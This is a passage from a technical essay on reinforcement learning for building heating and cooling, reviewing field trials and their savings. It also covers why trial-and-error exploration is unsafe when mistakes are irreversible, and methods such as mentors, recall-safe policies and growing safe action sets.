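| Slow dynamics | Quick decisions; safety limits | Reduces harm but slows learning |
| Bounded actions | Many continuous variables; safety limits | Learning and harm |
| Recoverable errors | Safety limits | Harm |
| Measurable reward | Unspecified aims; delays | Learning, and harm if the reward leaves out a danger |
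| Few hidden variables | Hidden or changing conditions; delays | Mainly learning |
| Working fallback controller | Safety limits | Harm |
| Enough possible gain | Few samples | Whether exploration is worth its cost |

Slow dynamics give people or a fallback controller time to react, but they limit how fast the agent can collect data. An agent that acts every ten minutes collects 144 transitions a day, while a robot that acts 20 times a second collects 72,000 an hour. Safety depends on how many decisions the agent or its fallback can make between the first sign of trouble and the damage.

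Bounds on actions shrink the search and rule out the most extreme mistakes. The number of possible actions matters less than how similar they are. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that millions of related actions are much easier to learn than a couple of hundred unrelated ones. A thermostat with a hundred settings is easy in this sense, because 20.1 degrees has almost the same effect as 20.2.

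A fallback controller can take over if the agent approaches a limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues advise against relying on one, though they don't elaborate. One good reason is that it only helps if it takes over while it can still correct the problem. It also needs to know the limits, which operators often take for granted and never write down, according to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. Violations are rare in the logs too, so an agent can't easily infer the limits from past operation.

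The last condition is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose exploration takes $d$ days and costs an extra $c$ a day, installation costs $K$, and the trained agent then saves $g$ a day. After $T$ days, the agent has paid for itself if

$$g\,(T-d) > c\,d + K.$$

Suppose an office spends $100 a day on energy. If the agent doubles the bill for three days and then saves 13 per cent, the office recovers the extra $300 in a little over three weeks. Exploration is therefore cheap if it does no lasting damage, and whether the agent is worth having depends mostly on $K$.

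### Six settings compared

The entries below are rough judgements about a typical case, not measurements.

| Setting | Time to react | Limits on actions | Worst likely error | Reward | Hidden variables | Fallback | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office heating | Hours | Thermostat range | Discomfort | Energy is easy to meter, comfort is not | Occupants, windows, sun | Existing thermostats | Modest |
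| Data-centre cooling | Minutes | Fan and valve ranges | Lost service, damaged servers | Easy to meter | Future server load | Existing controllers | Modest share of a large bill |
| Lane-following on an empty road | About a second | Steering and speed limits | Crash | Distance without intervention | Few | Safety driver | Small by itself |
| Busy intersection | Less than a second | No fixed range is always safe | Deaths | Near misses are hard to score | Other people's intentions | Driver may react too late | Large |
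| Power grid | Milliseconds to hours | Equipment ratings | Widespread blackout | Cost and frequency are measurable | Demand, faults | Operators and protective switches | Large |
| Hospital ventilator | Seconds to minutes | Pressure and volume limits | Injury or death | Blood oxygen is measurable, recovery comes late | The patient's condition | Clinicians and standard modes | Potentially large |

Office heating comes closest to meeting all seven conditions. Data-centre cooling is similar but allows less time to correct mistakes. The intersection meets almost none of the conditions, and the grid falls short mainly because one error can affect millions of people who never agreed to the experiment.

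A task can be easy to learn and still dangerous to explore, and the ventilator is the clearest example. In the simplest common model, the lung is a balloon at the end of a tube, and the pressure needed to fill it depends on two unknowns, the balloon's stiffness and the tube's resistance. An agent could estimate both from a few ordinary breaths. But it would also need to know how much pressure this patient's lungs can stand, and finding that limit by experiment would injure the patient. Lane-following is a milder example, since Kendall and colleagues' car learned it within minutes but needed a safety driver ready to intervene throughout. A more efficient learning algorithm wouldn't by itself make either task safe to explore.

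### What field trials have measured

Researchers have tested model predictive control or reinforcement learning in many real buildings. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers that describe 206 tests, 52 in residential buildings and 154 in commercial ones. About three-quarters of the commercial tests and nearly nine-tenths of the residential ones took place in working buildings, the rest in laboratories. Only 4 per cent of the research papers on these methods describe field demonstrations.

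Most of the tests used model-predictive control. Going by the review's summary tables, only 16 papers tested reinforcement learning, and in six of them the test lasted less than a week. The longest ran for a year in a three-storey building in Nashville and used 13 to 14 per cent less energy than was measured under the previous controller. Another saved nearly 17 per cent over 78 days in a Pittsburgh office.

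All of these reinforcement-learning agents started with prior data. One learned from a plant's logs without a simulator, although Khabbazi and colleagues, who list the paper describing it, write that every agent trained in a simulator first, because an untrained agent might damage equipment or take too long to learn. Logs are also prior data, so the field experiment closest to Jeen's setting is still the one on a data-centre floor, where Lazic and colleagues let an agent explore for three hours.

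The field tests do support one of Jeen's design choices, which is to have PEARL choose thermostat settings. In about three-quarters of the residential tests and 71 per cent of the commercial ones, the advanced controller likewise chose only setpoints (target values such as a room temperature), and existing controllers worked to reach them. This arrangement limits what the agent can do and leaves a working controller in place.

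The reported savings range from below zero to more than 80 per cent. Khabbazi and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how researchers measured the savings, and they identify three practices that seem to inflate them.

About a quarter of the tests compared the agent's measured energy use with a simulation of the old controller's energy use. Building models often have errors of 10 to 20 per cent, as large as the savings they are used to estimate, and researchers have to adjust the models by hand.

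Reported savings also tend to be larger in short tests. In residential buildings, the average cost saving was 57 per cent in tests shorter than a week and 22 per cent in longer ones. Khabbazi and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from heat stored in walls and floors. During a winter test, the agent can use up this heat by letting the building cool, and the old controller has to replace it after the test ends.

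The third practice is to control a few rooms and report the savings for those rooms alone. In commercial buildings, the average energy saving was 27 per cent when tests were done this way and 13 per cent when the agent controlled the whole building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) explains why. In its example, a room loses 45 watts to the outdoors for each degree of temperature difference, and exchanges 90 watts per degree with the rest of the building. If the agent lowers the room's temperature by one degree, the room's heater supplies 135 watts less. But the neighbouring rooms lose an extra 90 watts to that room, which their heaters must replace, so the building saves only 45 watts.

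When Khabbazi and Kircher simulated five cold days in this building, the agent appeared to save $1.83, about three times the $0.62 it actually saved. For a room with no outside wall, none of the apparent saving is real if energy prices are the same throughout the building and change slowly. None of the 46 papers in the review that covered only part of a commercial building explicitly corrected for this overestimate.

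Khabbazi and colleagues removed the tests with these problems, along with those that left out important details. The remaining 53 tests came from 29 per cent of the papers. The researchers weighted each test's savings by its duration, so a year-long test counted 52 times as much as a week-long one. Average energy savings were 22 per cent in residential buildings and 15 per cent in commercial ones, and average cost savings were 16 and 13 per cent respectively. These figures cover both model-predictive control and reinforcement learning.

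Jeen's agent, PEARL, cut emissions by about 31 per cent in one simulated building, twice the average energy saving in real commercial buildings. The two measures aren't identical and savings vary from building to building, but the gap adds to the suspicion that the rule-based controller PEARL was compared with was wasteful.

### Two cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of reinforcement learning in working commercial buildings. Researchers from DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a building controls supplier, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Their agent ran the chiller plants, which cool the water used to cool the buildings' air.

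Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, including temperature targets and which machines to run. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. The agent used a group of neural networks to predict how much energy the plant would use after each possible action, and whether any measurement would cross a limit.

People supplied a great deal of prior knowledge in the form of limits. The agent had to obey 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on its measurements. It could check the former directly, but it had to predict whether it would meet the latter. It kept an action only if

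$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction for a measurement, $\sigma$ is how much they disagree, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and $u$ is the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 8 degrees and $\alpha$ is 1. An action with a predicted peak of 7.4 degrees and a disagreement of 0.2 passes. One with a predicted peak of 7.2 and a disagreement of 1 fails, although its average prediction is lower, because the networks know too little about it.

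Among the actions that passed, the agent usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, counting disagreement against an action. On some steps it explored instead, counting disagreement in an action's favour. So the agent experimented in occupied buildings, but only with actions it predicted to be safe. If no action qualified, it returned control to the plant's existing rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

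This filter depends on its networks making accurate predictions, and an agent with no data has nothing to base those predictions on. Luo and colleagues began with less than a year of logs from the existing controller. That controller followed fixed rules, so many settings never changed, and the predictions of networks trained on its logs often did not depend on the agent's actions at all. Lazic and colleagues had found the same problem with records from their data centre. Luo and colleagues preferred to train on the data the agent produced once it was in control, which were much more useful.

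An agent without logs therefore loses something, but less than the volume of the logs suggests. Luo and colleagues also used the logs to work out how the plant should respond to each setting. They then tested the networks, for example by checking whether they predicted a sensible change in energy use when the water temperature target moved by half a degree Fahrenheit. These tests let them reject bad models before the agent took control.

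The trial measured savings by alternating the agent and the existing controller daily for three months. The comparison excluded the first two hours after each handover and used only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use complex, and it respected the limits about as well as the existing controller. Trane had tuned that controller before the trial, so it was a stronger baseline than the controllers at most plants.

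This is good evidence, with some reservations. The reward counts only the chiller plant's energy use. If the agent supplied warmer water, fans elsewhere in the building might have used more energy, which the reported saving would not include. Two hours may also be too short to remove the effects of the previous day, since heat stored in a building can take several days to settle, though this carryover probably matters less here than in tests where the agent lets room temperatures drift.

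The saving grew over the three months. This may be because the agent learned, but Luo and colleagues also fixed software problems during the trial, and the weather became cooler. They could not test which parts of the system mattered, because each test would have taken too long.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public first-hand source showing that the controller isn't a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to Google's, but an agent that picks the action it predicts will use the least energy could reasonably be called either reinforcement learning or predictive control. Under either name, the agent in the two cooling plants needed prior data, which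 is what matters for Jeen's question.

### Sensors, occupants and seasons

Real buildings also have more hidden variables than simulated ones. In the cooling plants, temperature readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Chillers gradually lost efficiency as dirt and minerals built up inside, and recovered when someone cleaned them. Programmers changed the software that carried out the agent's commands several times during the trial. After each change, some of the agent's old transitions no longer described the plant.

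Luo and colleagues' agent learned to compensate for some sensor errors. It had about 300 new transitions a day to learn from, and managers expected it to match the existing controller within a few weeks, whereas PEARL begins with 18 transitions, all of which a single faulty sensor could distort. Without earlier records or knowledge of the plant, neither the agent nor its owner could easily distinguish a faulty sensor from an unusual building.

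Occupants are harder to predict than equipment. The cooling load in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside, whereas the load in a Google data centre is relatively stable. People also differ in what they find comfortable. In a 19-day test that Khabbazi and colleagues list, a model-predictive controller reduced thermal dissatisfaction in an open-plan office by 23 per cent but used more energy. Whether this is a success depends on how the owner weighs comfort against cost, which sensors can't measure.

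A reward can also leave out something important. In the Mixed-Use building, PEARL controls the air flow, but its reward counts only emissions and temperature. If some of that air comes from outside, the agent could improve its score by giving people less fresh air to lower emissions. A minimum air flow would prevent this, but someone has to know it is needed and set it before the agent starts.

Seasons are a problem because an agent that starts in July has no experience of November. Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, using the Smart Buildings Control Suite, a simulator calibrated with records from a real building. They trained two model-free agents on two weeks of July weather, then tested them on two-week periods starting in August, September, October and November. Both agents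 beat the building's existing schedule in every test period.

This is encouraging, but the agents had plenty of data. Goldfeder and colleagues gave them 6,720 transitions from the existing schedule at the start. They call this seven days of data, but at one transition every 15 minutes it is 70. The agents then took 15,000 more steps by repeating the same two weeks of July about 11 times, which an agent in a real building couldn't do.

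The existing schedule also seems to have been easy to beat. Goldfeder and colleagues made fixed schedules by averaging an agent's actions over each week, and even these did better than the building's own. They conclude that the existing schedule was inefficient and that people could probably design simple improvements to it. The comparison somewhat overstates the new schedules' advantage, because each was tested in the same weather that the agent had acted in.

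A schedule averaged over eight hours or less performed almost as well as the agent. Such a schedule partly meets the demand for controllers that people can understand, since a manager can read it before using it. The result also confirms that buildings respond slowly enough for an agent to make few decisions without losing much performance.

### The cost of installation

Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed mention costs, of which labour seems to be the largest. A project to install model-predictive control on two office floors in Berkeley took 239 person-days: 70 for preparation, 79 for building and integrating the model, 30 for software and 60 for deployment. A similar project in a detached house in Indiana took 190 days, of which 40 would have to be repeated for every new house.

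At $500 a day, those 40 days cost $20,000. If the household spends $2,000 a year on heating and cooling, a 16 per cent saving is $320 a year, and the controller takes more than 60 years to pay for itself. An office has a better chance of recovering the cost. At the same daily rate, 239 days cost about $120,000, which a 13 per cent saving would repay in five years if the annual energy bill were about $184,000. Later installations should be cheaper, because some of the work only has to be done once.

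The strongest practical argument for an agent that learns without prior data is that it might replace the work of building a model, which would have saved up to a third of the labour in the Berkeley project. But someone would still have to install sensors, connect the agent to the building's systems, get approval from the IT department and fix problems.

Someone would also have to specify the limits, which was difficult in the cooling plants. Managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they struggled to write down every rule in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, so that no action was allowed. An agent without prior data needs these limits even more, because it can't yet predict the consequences of its actions. Khabbazi and colleagues urge researchers to concentrate on algorithms that need fewer sensors and less time to install. Jeen's approach, PEARL, reduces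 modelling time but needs dozens of measurements.

### When a building stops being a mild setting

Whether an ordinary office meets the conditions depends partly on the weather. In the crude house model, the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature shrinks by a tenth each hour when the heater is off. If it is 10 degrees outside, the house can't fall below 10, and a bad decision causes only discomfort. If it is 15 below zero outside and 20 degrees inside, the house reaches freezing in about eight hours, and pipes in the outer walls may freeze sooner. A burst pipe can flood several floors, and turning the heating back on won't repair it.

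Extreme heat also makes it harder for the agent to recover from a mistake. Suppose the same house has an air conditioner that can cool it by at most 2 degrees an hour, and the agent has let the indoor temperature rise to 30. Bringing it down to 24 takes about three and a half hours on a 30-degree day but almost nine on a 40-degree day, because most of the air conditioner's power goes into removing the heat that keeps coming in. This is unpleasant for a healthy office worker but could be fatal for a frail person at home. The agent also has less to gain in such weather. In the cooling plants, it saved less when the load and the outdoor temperature were high, probably because the machines were already running near their limits.

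Hospitals and some laboratories need ventilation for safety as well as comfort. Operating theatres use air pressure to keep germs out, isolation rooms use it to keep them in, and chemical laboratories rely on air flow to carry fumes away. If an agent explores by turning down a fan, the pressure can reverse within moments. The energy meter would record a saving, while a resulting infection might not appear for days and might never be traced to the ventilation. An agent could still adjust the temperature in a hospital's offices, as long as it had no control over the air flow in rooms that need it for safety.

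The review lists two sets of field tests that included hospitals, both with model-predictive control. One covered a hospital, a courthouse, a school and an office for 108 to 170 days each, with energy savings from −0.4 to 8.9 per cent. The other ran for four days in the operating and waiting rooms of a Brazilian hospital, and its saving of about 5 per cent comes from simulation. Neither is evidence that an agent could explore in a hospital without prior data.

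An office in mild weather, with working thermostats and a minimum air flow, is the best candidate for such an agent. An owner could switch the agent on in spring or autumn, when mistakes do the least damage. Luo and colleagues also ran their trials between the warm and cool seasons, which exposed the agent to varied weather. But an agent that starts in a mild October will have no data from freezing weather when the first hard frost comes.

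## Why is trial and error unsafe when mistakes cannot be undone?

An agent that starts in October could learn what frost does to a building by letting the pipes freeze, but the pipes would burst. A state like this is a trap, meaning that the agent can never recover the reward it could have had. A small example shows that better learning algorithms don't remove the problem.

### One untried action

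Suppose an agent has two actions. It knows that one gives 0.5 points per step, and it has never tried the other. In a good world, the untried action gives 1 point every time. In a bad world, using it once ends all reward. The run lasts $T$ steps.

Until the agent tries the new action, the two worlds look identical, so it has to behave the same way in both. Suppose it uses the familiar action for $\tau$ steps and then tries the other, with $\tau = T$ if it never does. In the good world, the best policy earns $T$ and the agent earns at most $\tau/2 + (T-\tau)$, so its regret is at least $\tau/2$. In the bad world, the best policy earns $T/2$ and the agent earns $\tau/2$, so its regret is $(T-\tau)/2$. Together these come to at least

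$$\frac{\tau}{2}+\frac{T-\tau}{2}=\frac{T}{2}.$$

Whatever the agent does, its regret in one of the two worlds is therefore at least $T/4$. The same bound holds on average if it decides by tossing a coin. Over 1,000 steps, it can lose 250 points. In the linear quadratic problem, the average loss per step shrank as the run got longer, but here it does not.

Waiting doesn't help, because taking the familiar action gives the agent no information about the other one. If the agent gives the good world a probability $p$, its best choice is to try the other action when $p$ is above one half. But it needs a reason for its value of $p$, and even if $p = 0.9$ is correct, trying the action ends all reward in one environment out of ten.

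*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and uses it to show that an agent in an unknown environment can't have a meaningful guarantee without some further assumption.

### How the usual guarantees avoid traps

Most learning algorithms with regret guarantees eventually try every kind of behaviour, and their designers justify this by assuming that no mistake is permanent.

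Some analyses assume that the agent regularly returns to a starting state, as Kendall and colleagues' car did when the safety driver put it back in its lane. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other by its own actions. If it can always get back to a good state within $D$ steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most about $D$ points of reward per mistake. Total regret then stays low as long as mistakes become rare. If the environment has a trap that the agent cannot escape, $D$ is infinite and the loss has no such limit. Chen and Hazan make a similar assumption for linear systems. Their agent can drive the state exponentially far from zero because it can always bring it back.

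The agent can also be judged against the best it could do from its current state, rather than from the beginning. An agent that has fallen into a trap then counts as optimal, even if it has already flooded a building, because no policy could do any better from there.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an environment ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. They complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They write that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much.

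### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that, without the assumption, it can be too much to ask even that the agent eventually does well.

Cohen and colleagues study agents that are asymptotically optimal. In every environment that a computer program could describe, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current situation. This is a weaker requirement than low regret because it doesn't count the reward the agent lost along the way. They also assume that the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever. They prove that any event one can specify will then, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses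 the ability to do so. For a capable machine, losing that ability would mean losing many others as well.

The proof works because the agent can't rule out that another attempt at a risky course of action would bring a large reward. If it gives up after 50 attempts, its records are still consistent with an environment in which the 51st brings maximal reward forever. A program could describe that environment, so an agent that must do well in every environment a program could describe has to try again, and the same reasoning applies to the 52nd attempt. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

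An agent can avoid this by giving up on optimality. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives nothing until some unknown time and a reward of 1 after that, with a 50 per cent chance that it never gives any reward. An agent that maximises its expected discounted reward should test the second action at the start, because a single test raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tests again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 99 per cent, and further tests aren't worth the lost reward. The agent then stops taking risks, though it may miss a better action.

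The theorem gives no time scale, and it applies to agents that rule out no computable environment, which is not how people design real controllers, such as those for heating. It still matters for agents without prior data, because it shows that an agent in a dangerous environment needs reasons to leave some actions untried. If those reasons can't come from data, people have to supply them in some other form.

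### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel propose that an agent should explore only places it can probably return from. They suppose that someone may recall the agent at any moment. A policy is $\delta$-safe if, wherever the agent is when recalled, a return policy would bring it home with probability at least $\delta$, given the agent's initial beliefs. They compare this to a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land safely by shutting down the engine.

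The definition has to take account of what the agent doesn't know. Suppose a rover can slide down a slope, and it believes there is a 50 per cent chance that every attempt to climb back up will succeed and a 50 per cent chance that none will. If the rover averages these possibilities into one model, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success in that model, so it expects to get out after a few tries. But there is a 50 per cent chance that it will stay at the bottom forever. An agent that plans with its single best estimate of the dynamics can make this mistake even if the estimate is as good as the data allow.

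Lists of safe states and actions aren't enough either, since an action may be acceptable once but not a thousand times. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety for whole policies. Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a condition that is easy to check, but their agent sometimes rejects safe policies because the condition is stricter.

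They tested this by simulating a rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the reduction in its uncertainty about the heights.

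| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Another rover required a 98 per cent chance of return, but it calculated that chance from the averaged model and did just as badly. So when an environment contains traps, caution can help an agent learn more.

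But the rover had a lot of prior knowledge. It started with a satellite map of the terrain, knew which slopes it could climb, and could measure heights ahead of it before moving. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about a state before entering it. A rover can see a cliff from a distance, but a heating controller with no data has no comparable way to detect that a pipe is about to freeze. $\delta$ also refers to the agent's beliefs, so a rover with a wrong map could satisfy the condition and still drive into a crater.

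### Asking someone who knows

A person can often tell an agent what would happen without anyone having to try it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. At each step $t$, the agent's action has a probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product

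$$\mu_1\times\mu_2\times\cdots\times\mu_T,$$

which is its chance of getting through the whole run. With a product, small risks add up quickly. An agent that is 99.99 per cent safe at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 steps.

The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice given in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the mentor would take action $a'$ in situation $x'$, and the agent takes $a'$ in situation $x$ instead of what the mentor would do there, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

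Even with this assumption, they prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To see why, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. If $L$ is 1, a wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. Over a million steps, an agent that has asked about only a small fraction of the sections will choose wrongly about half the time, or about 500,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about four in a million, while a mentor who knew the safe action in every section would have faced no risk.

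Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. The agent can then avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. It records each situation in which it asked and the mentor's answer. At each step it picks an action and takes it if the mentor chose the same action in a similar recorded situation; otherwise it asks the mentor.

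A useful controller has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2024 and solved a version of it in their 2025 paper. Their agent has a single run with no resets, some of its actions may be irreversible, and it may never see the same state twice. Its average regret per step still tends to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help. Regret is measured against the mentor's performance, so an agent with a mediocre mentor is guaranteed only mediocre performance.

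Plaut and colleagues describe the agent as starting with no prior knowledge. It starts with no data about its environment, but it needs to know the class of policies that contains the mentor's and have a measure of how similar two situations are. It can also ask the mentor for help, and the mentor probably knows a great deal.

The number of questions the agent has to ask may be a more serious problem. In one of the 2025 bounds, it grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of quantities that describe a situation. For a year of ten-minute steps, the formula gives about 3,500 questions with a single measurement, and more than 45,000 with the 37 measurements that Jeen's PEARL had in the Mixed-Use building. That is a question at most of the steps. The formula omits constant factors and covers the worst case, and temperatures in neighbouring rooms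 tend to move together, so a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. But the bound is not a reliable basis for planning a building's staffing.

Cohen and colleagues had earlier designed an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. It does this less and less often, and in the long run it collects at least as much reward as the mentor. They tested an approximate version in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where a fifth of the squares were likely to contain traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 per cent of steps and collected more reward than its mentor, because it learned where the rewards were. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

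The guarantee for Mentee covers reward rather than safety. Cohen and colleagues point out that Mentee could still destroy itself when it isn't exploring, if it draws the wrong conclusion from what it has seen. They also note that a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if the agent proposed them. For example, a caretaker who has never switched off every heater during a cold spell may never have thought about what would happen.

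### Growing outwards from something safe

An agent can explore safely without a mentor if it starts in a state known to be safe and knows the maximum rate at which conditions can change as it moves away. Suppose the pressure in a boiler must not exceed 3 bar. At a water temperature of 50 degrees the pressure is 1.5 bar, and an engineer guarantees that it rises by at most 0.1 bar per degree. Every temperature up to 65 degrees is therefore safe. The agent goes to 65 degrees and measures 2.25 bar, less than the 3 bar it had to allow for. The remaining 0.75 bar lets it go to 72.5 degrees, and the next measurement lets it go to 76.25. If the pressure keeps rising by 0.05 bar per degree, the agent gets ever closer to the true limit of 80 degrees without crossing it.

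The agent needs both the safe starting temperature and the engineer's limit. It might cause damage before its first reading if it didn't start at a safe temperature, and without the limit it couldn't infer anything about 66 degrees from a safe reading at 65. Even with both, it can't jump across a dangerous region to reach a better one beyond it.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses this idea to explore an unknown map with a rover. It extends safe Bayesian optimisation, the approach behind the SafeOpt algorithm, from single choices to sequences of moves. A Gaussian process replaces the engineer's limit by predicting the safety of nearby states with a margin of error. The rover makes only moves that satisfy the safety limit and leave it able to return. The method applies to environments with a finite number of states, where an action taken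 in a given state always has the same result.

In *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017) developed a method for noisy linear systems with the cooling of Google's data centres in mind. It calculates how far an agent can safely widen a conservative range of settings. Lazic and colleagues later suggested widening such a range at sites without records.

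Their agent knows one action that is safe if it applies it continuously. In a data centre, this could be running the fans and chilled water at very high settings, which is expensive but keeps the servers cool. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It fits a linear model to its data and calculates how large the model's error could be, given the amount and variety of the data.
2. It considers every model within that error, since the true one is very probably among them.
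3. It looks for the largest ball of actions around the safe one such that no sequence of actions from the ball breaks a limit under any of those models.
4. It explores freely inside the ball and adds the results to its data.

A simplified example shows how the ball grows. Let $x$ be the rise in air temperature above its level at the safe fan setting, and suppose the agent lowers the fan speed by $z$ percentage points. The temperature follows $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + bz$, and $x$ must not exceed 5 degrees. If the fans stay at the lower speed, $x$ settles at $10bz$. The agent estimates that $b$ is 0.1, but it could be as high as 0.2, so the agent can lower the speed by at most 2.5 points. With four times as much data, the error halves, $b$ can be at most 0.15, and the limit rises to 3.3 points. If the agent knew that $b$ was exactly 0.1, the limit would be 5 points. Larger changes also provide more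 information about $b$, so the error should shrink faster as the ball grows.

The agent has to check whole sequences of actions because an action can be safe at the next step and still make a later accident unavoidable. Lu and colleagues give an example in which the first of two state variables has a limit of 1. One action leaves that variable at 0.25, within the limit, but sets the second variable to 1. At the following step, the first variable becomes half its old value plus the second, or 1.125, whatever the agent does. The agent knows the dynamics exactly and there is no noise, so the accident happens only because the agent looked just one step ahead.

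The method requires a linear system that settles down under a constant action. If the 0.9 in the example above could actually be 0.95, heat would linger longer and the first safe reduction would fall from 2.5 points to 1.25. If it could be 1, no lasting reduction would be provably safe. Lu and colleagues also found their exact bounds too cautious, so they replaced them with a numerical search for the worst case. Such a search can miss the worst case, so finding no violation doesn't prove that there is none.

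Starting is also difficult, because an agent that only repeats the safe action learns nothing about the effect of changing it. Its error then has no finite bound, and the ball can't grow. Someone must provide earlier data with some variety, or confirm that a small range of actions around the safe one is also safe. Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cooling unit with five state variables and two controls, where experts had supplied the safe action. The tests required only that the expected temperature stay within its limit, which is weaker than requiring the actual temperature to do so.

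### Penalties and margins of error

If an agent learns its reward by experience, adding a large penalty for accidents doesn't help until after the first accident. Ha and colleagues' robot, for example, had to fall before it could learn to avoid falling.

An agent that starts with the reward formula, like PEARL, can score 17 degrees as bad before any room has been that cold. But to avoid that temperature, it must also predict which actions lead there, and without data it has no reliable dynamics model to predict them with.

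A penalty can even make exploration more dangerous. Suppose a burst pipe carries a penalty of 1,000 points, and PEARL predicts a 10 per cent chance that a plan will burst one. The penalty alone gives the plan's reward a standard deviation of 300 points. PEARL explores by seeking uncertain rewards, so it would tend to favour that plan. In Cohen and colleagues' grid, each trap subtracted 30 points at every step forever, while a reward added 1 point. The exploring agents' models of each square included the possibility of a trap, but the agents still fell into traps.

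Avoiding whatever it is unsure about is a sensible strategy for an agent as long as it estimates its own uncertainty correctly. But it can check that estimate only by comparing predictions with outcomes. Near a trap it has no outcomes to compare, and it will never get any if it is properly cautious.

Where an agent has no data, its margin of error comes from assumptions. Far from its observations, a Gaussian process bases this margin on the size of change it assumed at the start. If the response to frost is 50 times larger than any response the agent has observed, the margin is far too small. PEARL's five neural networks have a similar weakness. They learn from the same building, so they can all extend the same mild-weather pattern below zero and make similar wrong predictions.

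Asking for help has the same problem, because the agent must recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. A pipe at 1 degree and a pipe at −1 degree are close in temperature, but water can freeze only in the second. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at a certain size, and reply that a good description of the situation would place spots just below and just above that size far apart. That is true, but whoever chooses such a description for the pipes needs prior knowledge of freezing.

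### What "zero violation" assumes

Papers from 2025 and 2026 continue to make learning safer, and some make strong claims. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) sets a useful standard for judging them. In safe exploration, every policy the agent uses while learning, not only the final one, must be safe and remain safe indefinitely. An agent can't ensure safety by ceasing to act just before an unsafe state, since a car speeding towards a wall will hit it even if the driver does nothing more.

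*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "Zero Constraint Violation" in its subtitle, but one of its theorems allows violations during an initial phase, when the agent has to estimate a safe policy. Each policy it runs in this phase may exceed the safety limit by up to a fixed amount $d$, so the total violation can reach $d\,t_s$ over $t_s$ episodes. Every policy the agent runs after that is safe, with high probability. The bound on $t_s$ grows with the fourth power of episode length and the square of the number of states, so the phase may be long. The agent also learns in separate episodes, whereas a building never returns to its starting state.

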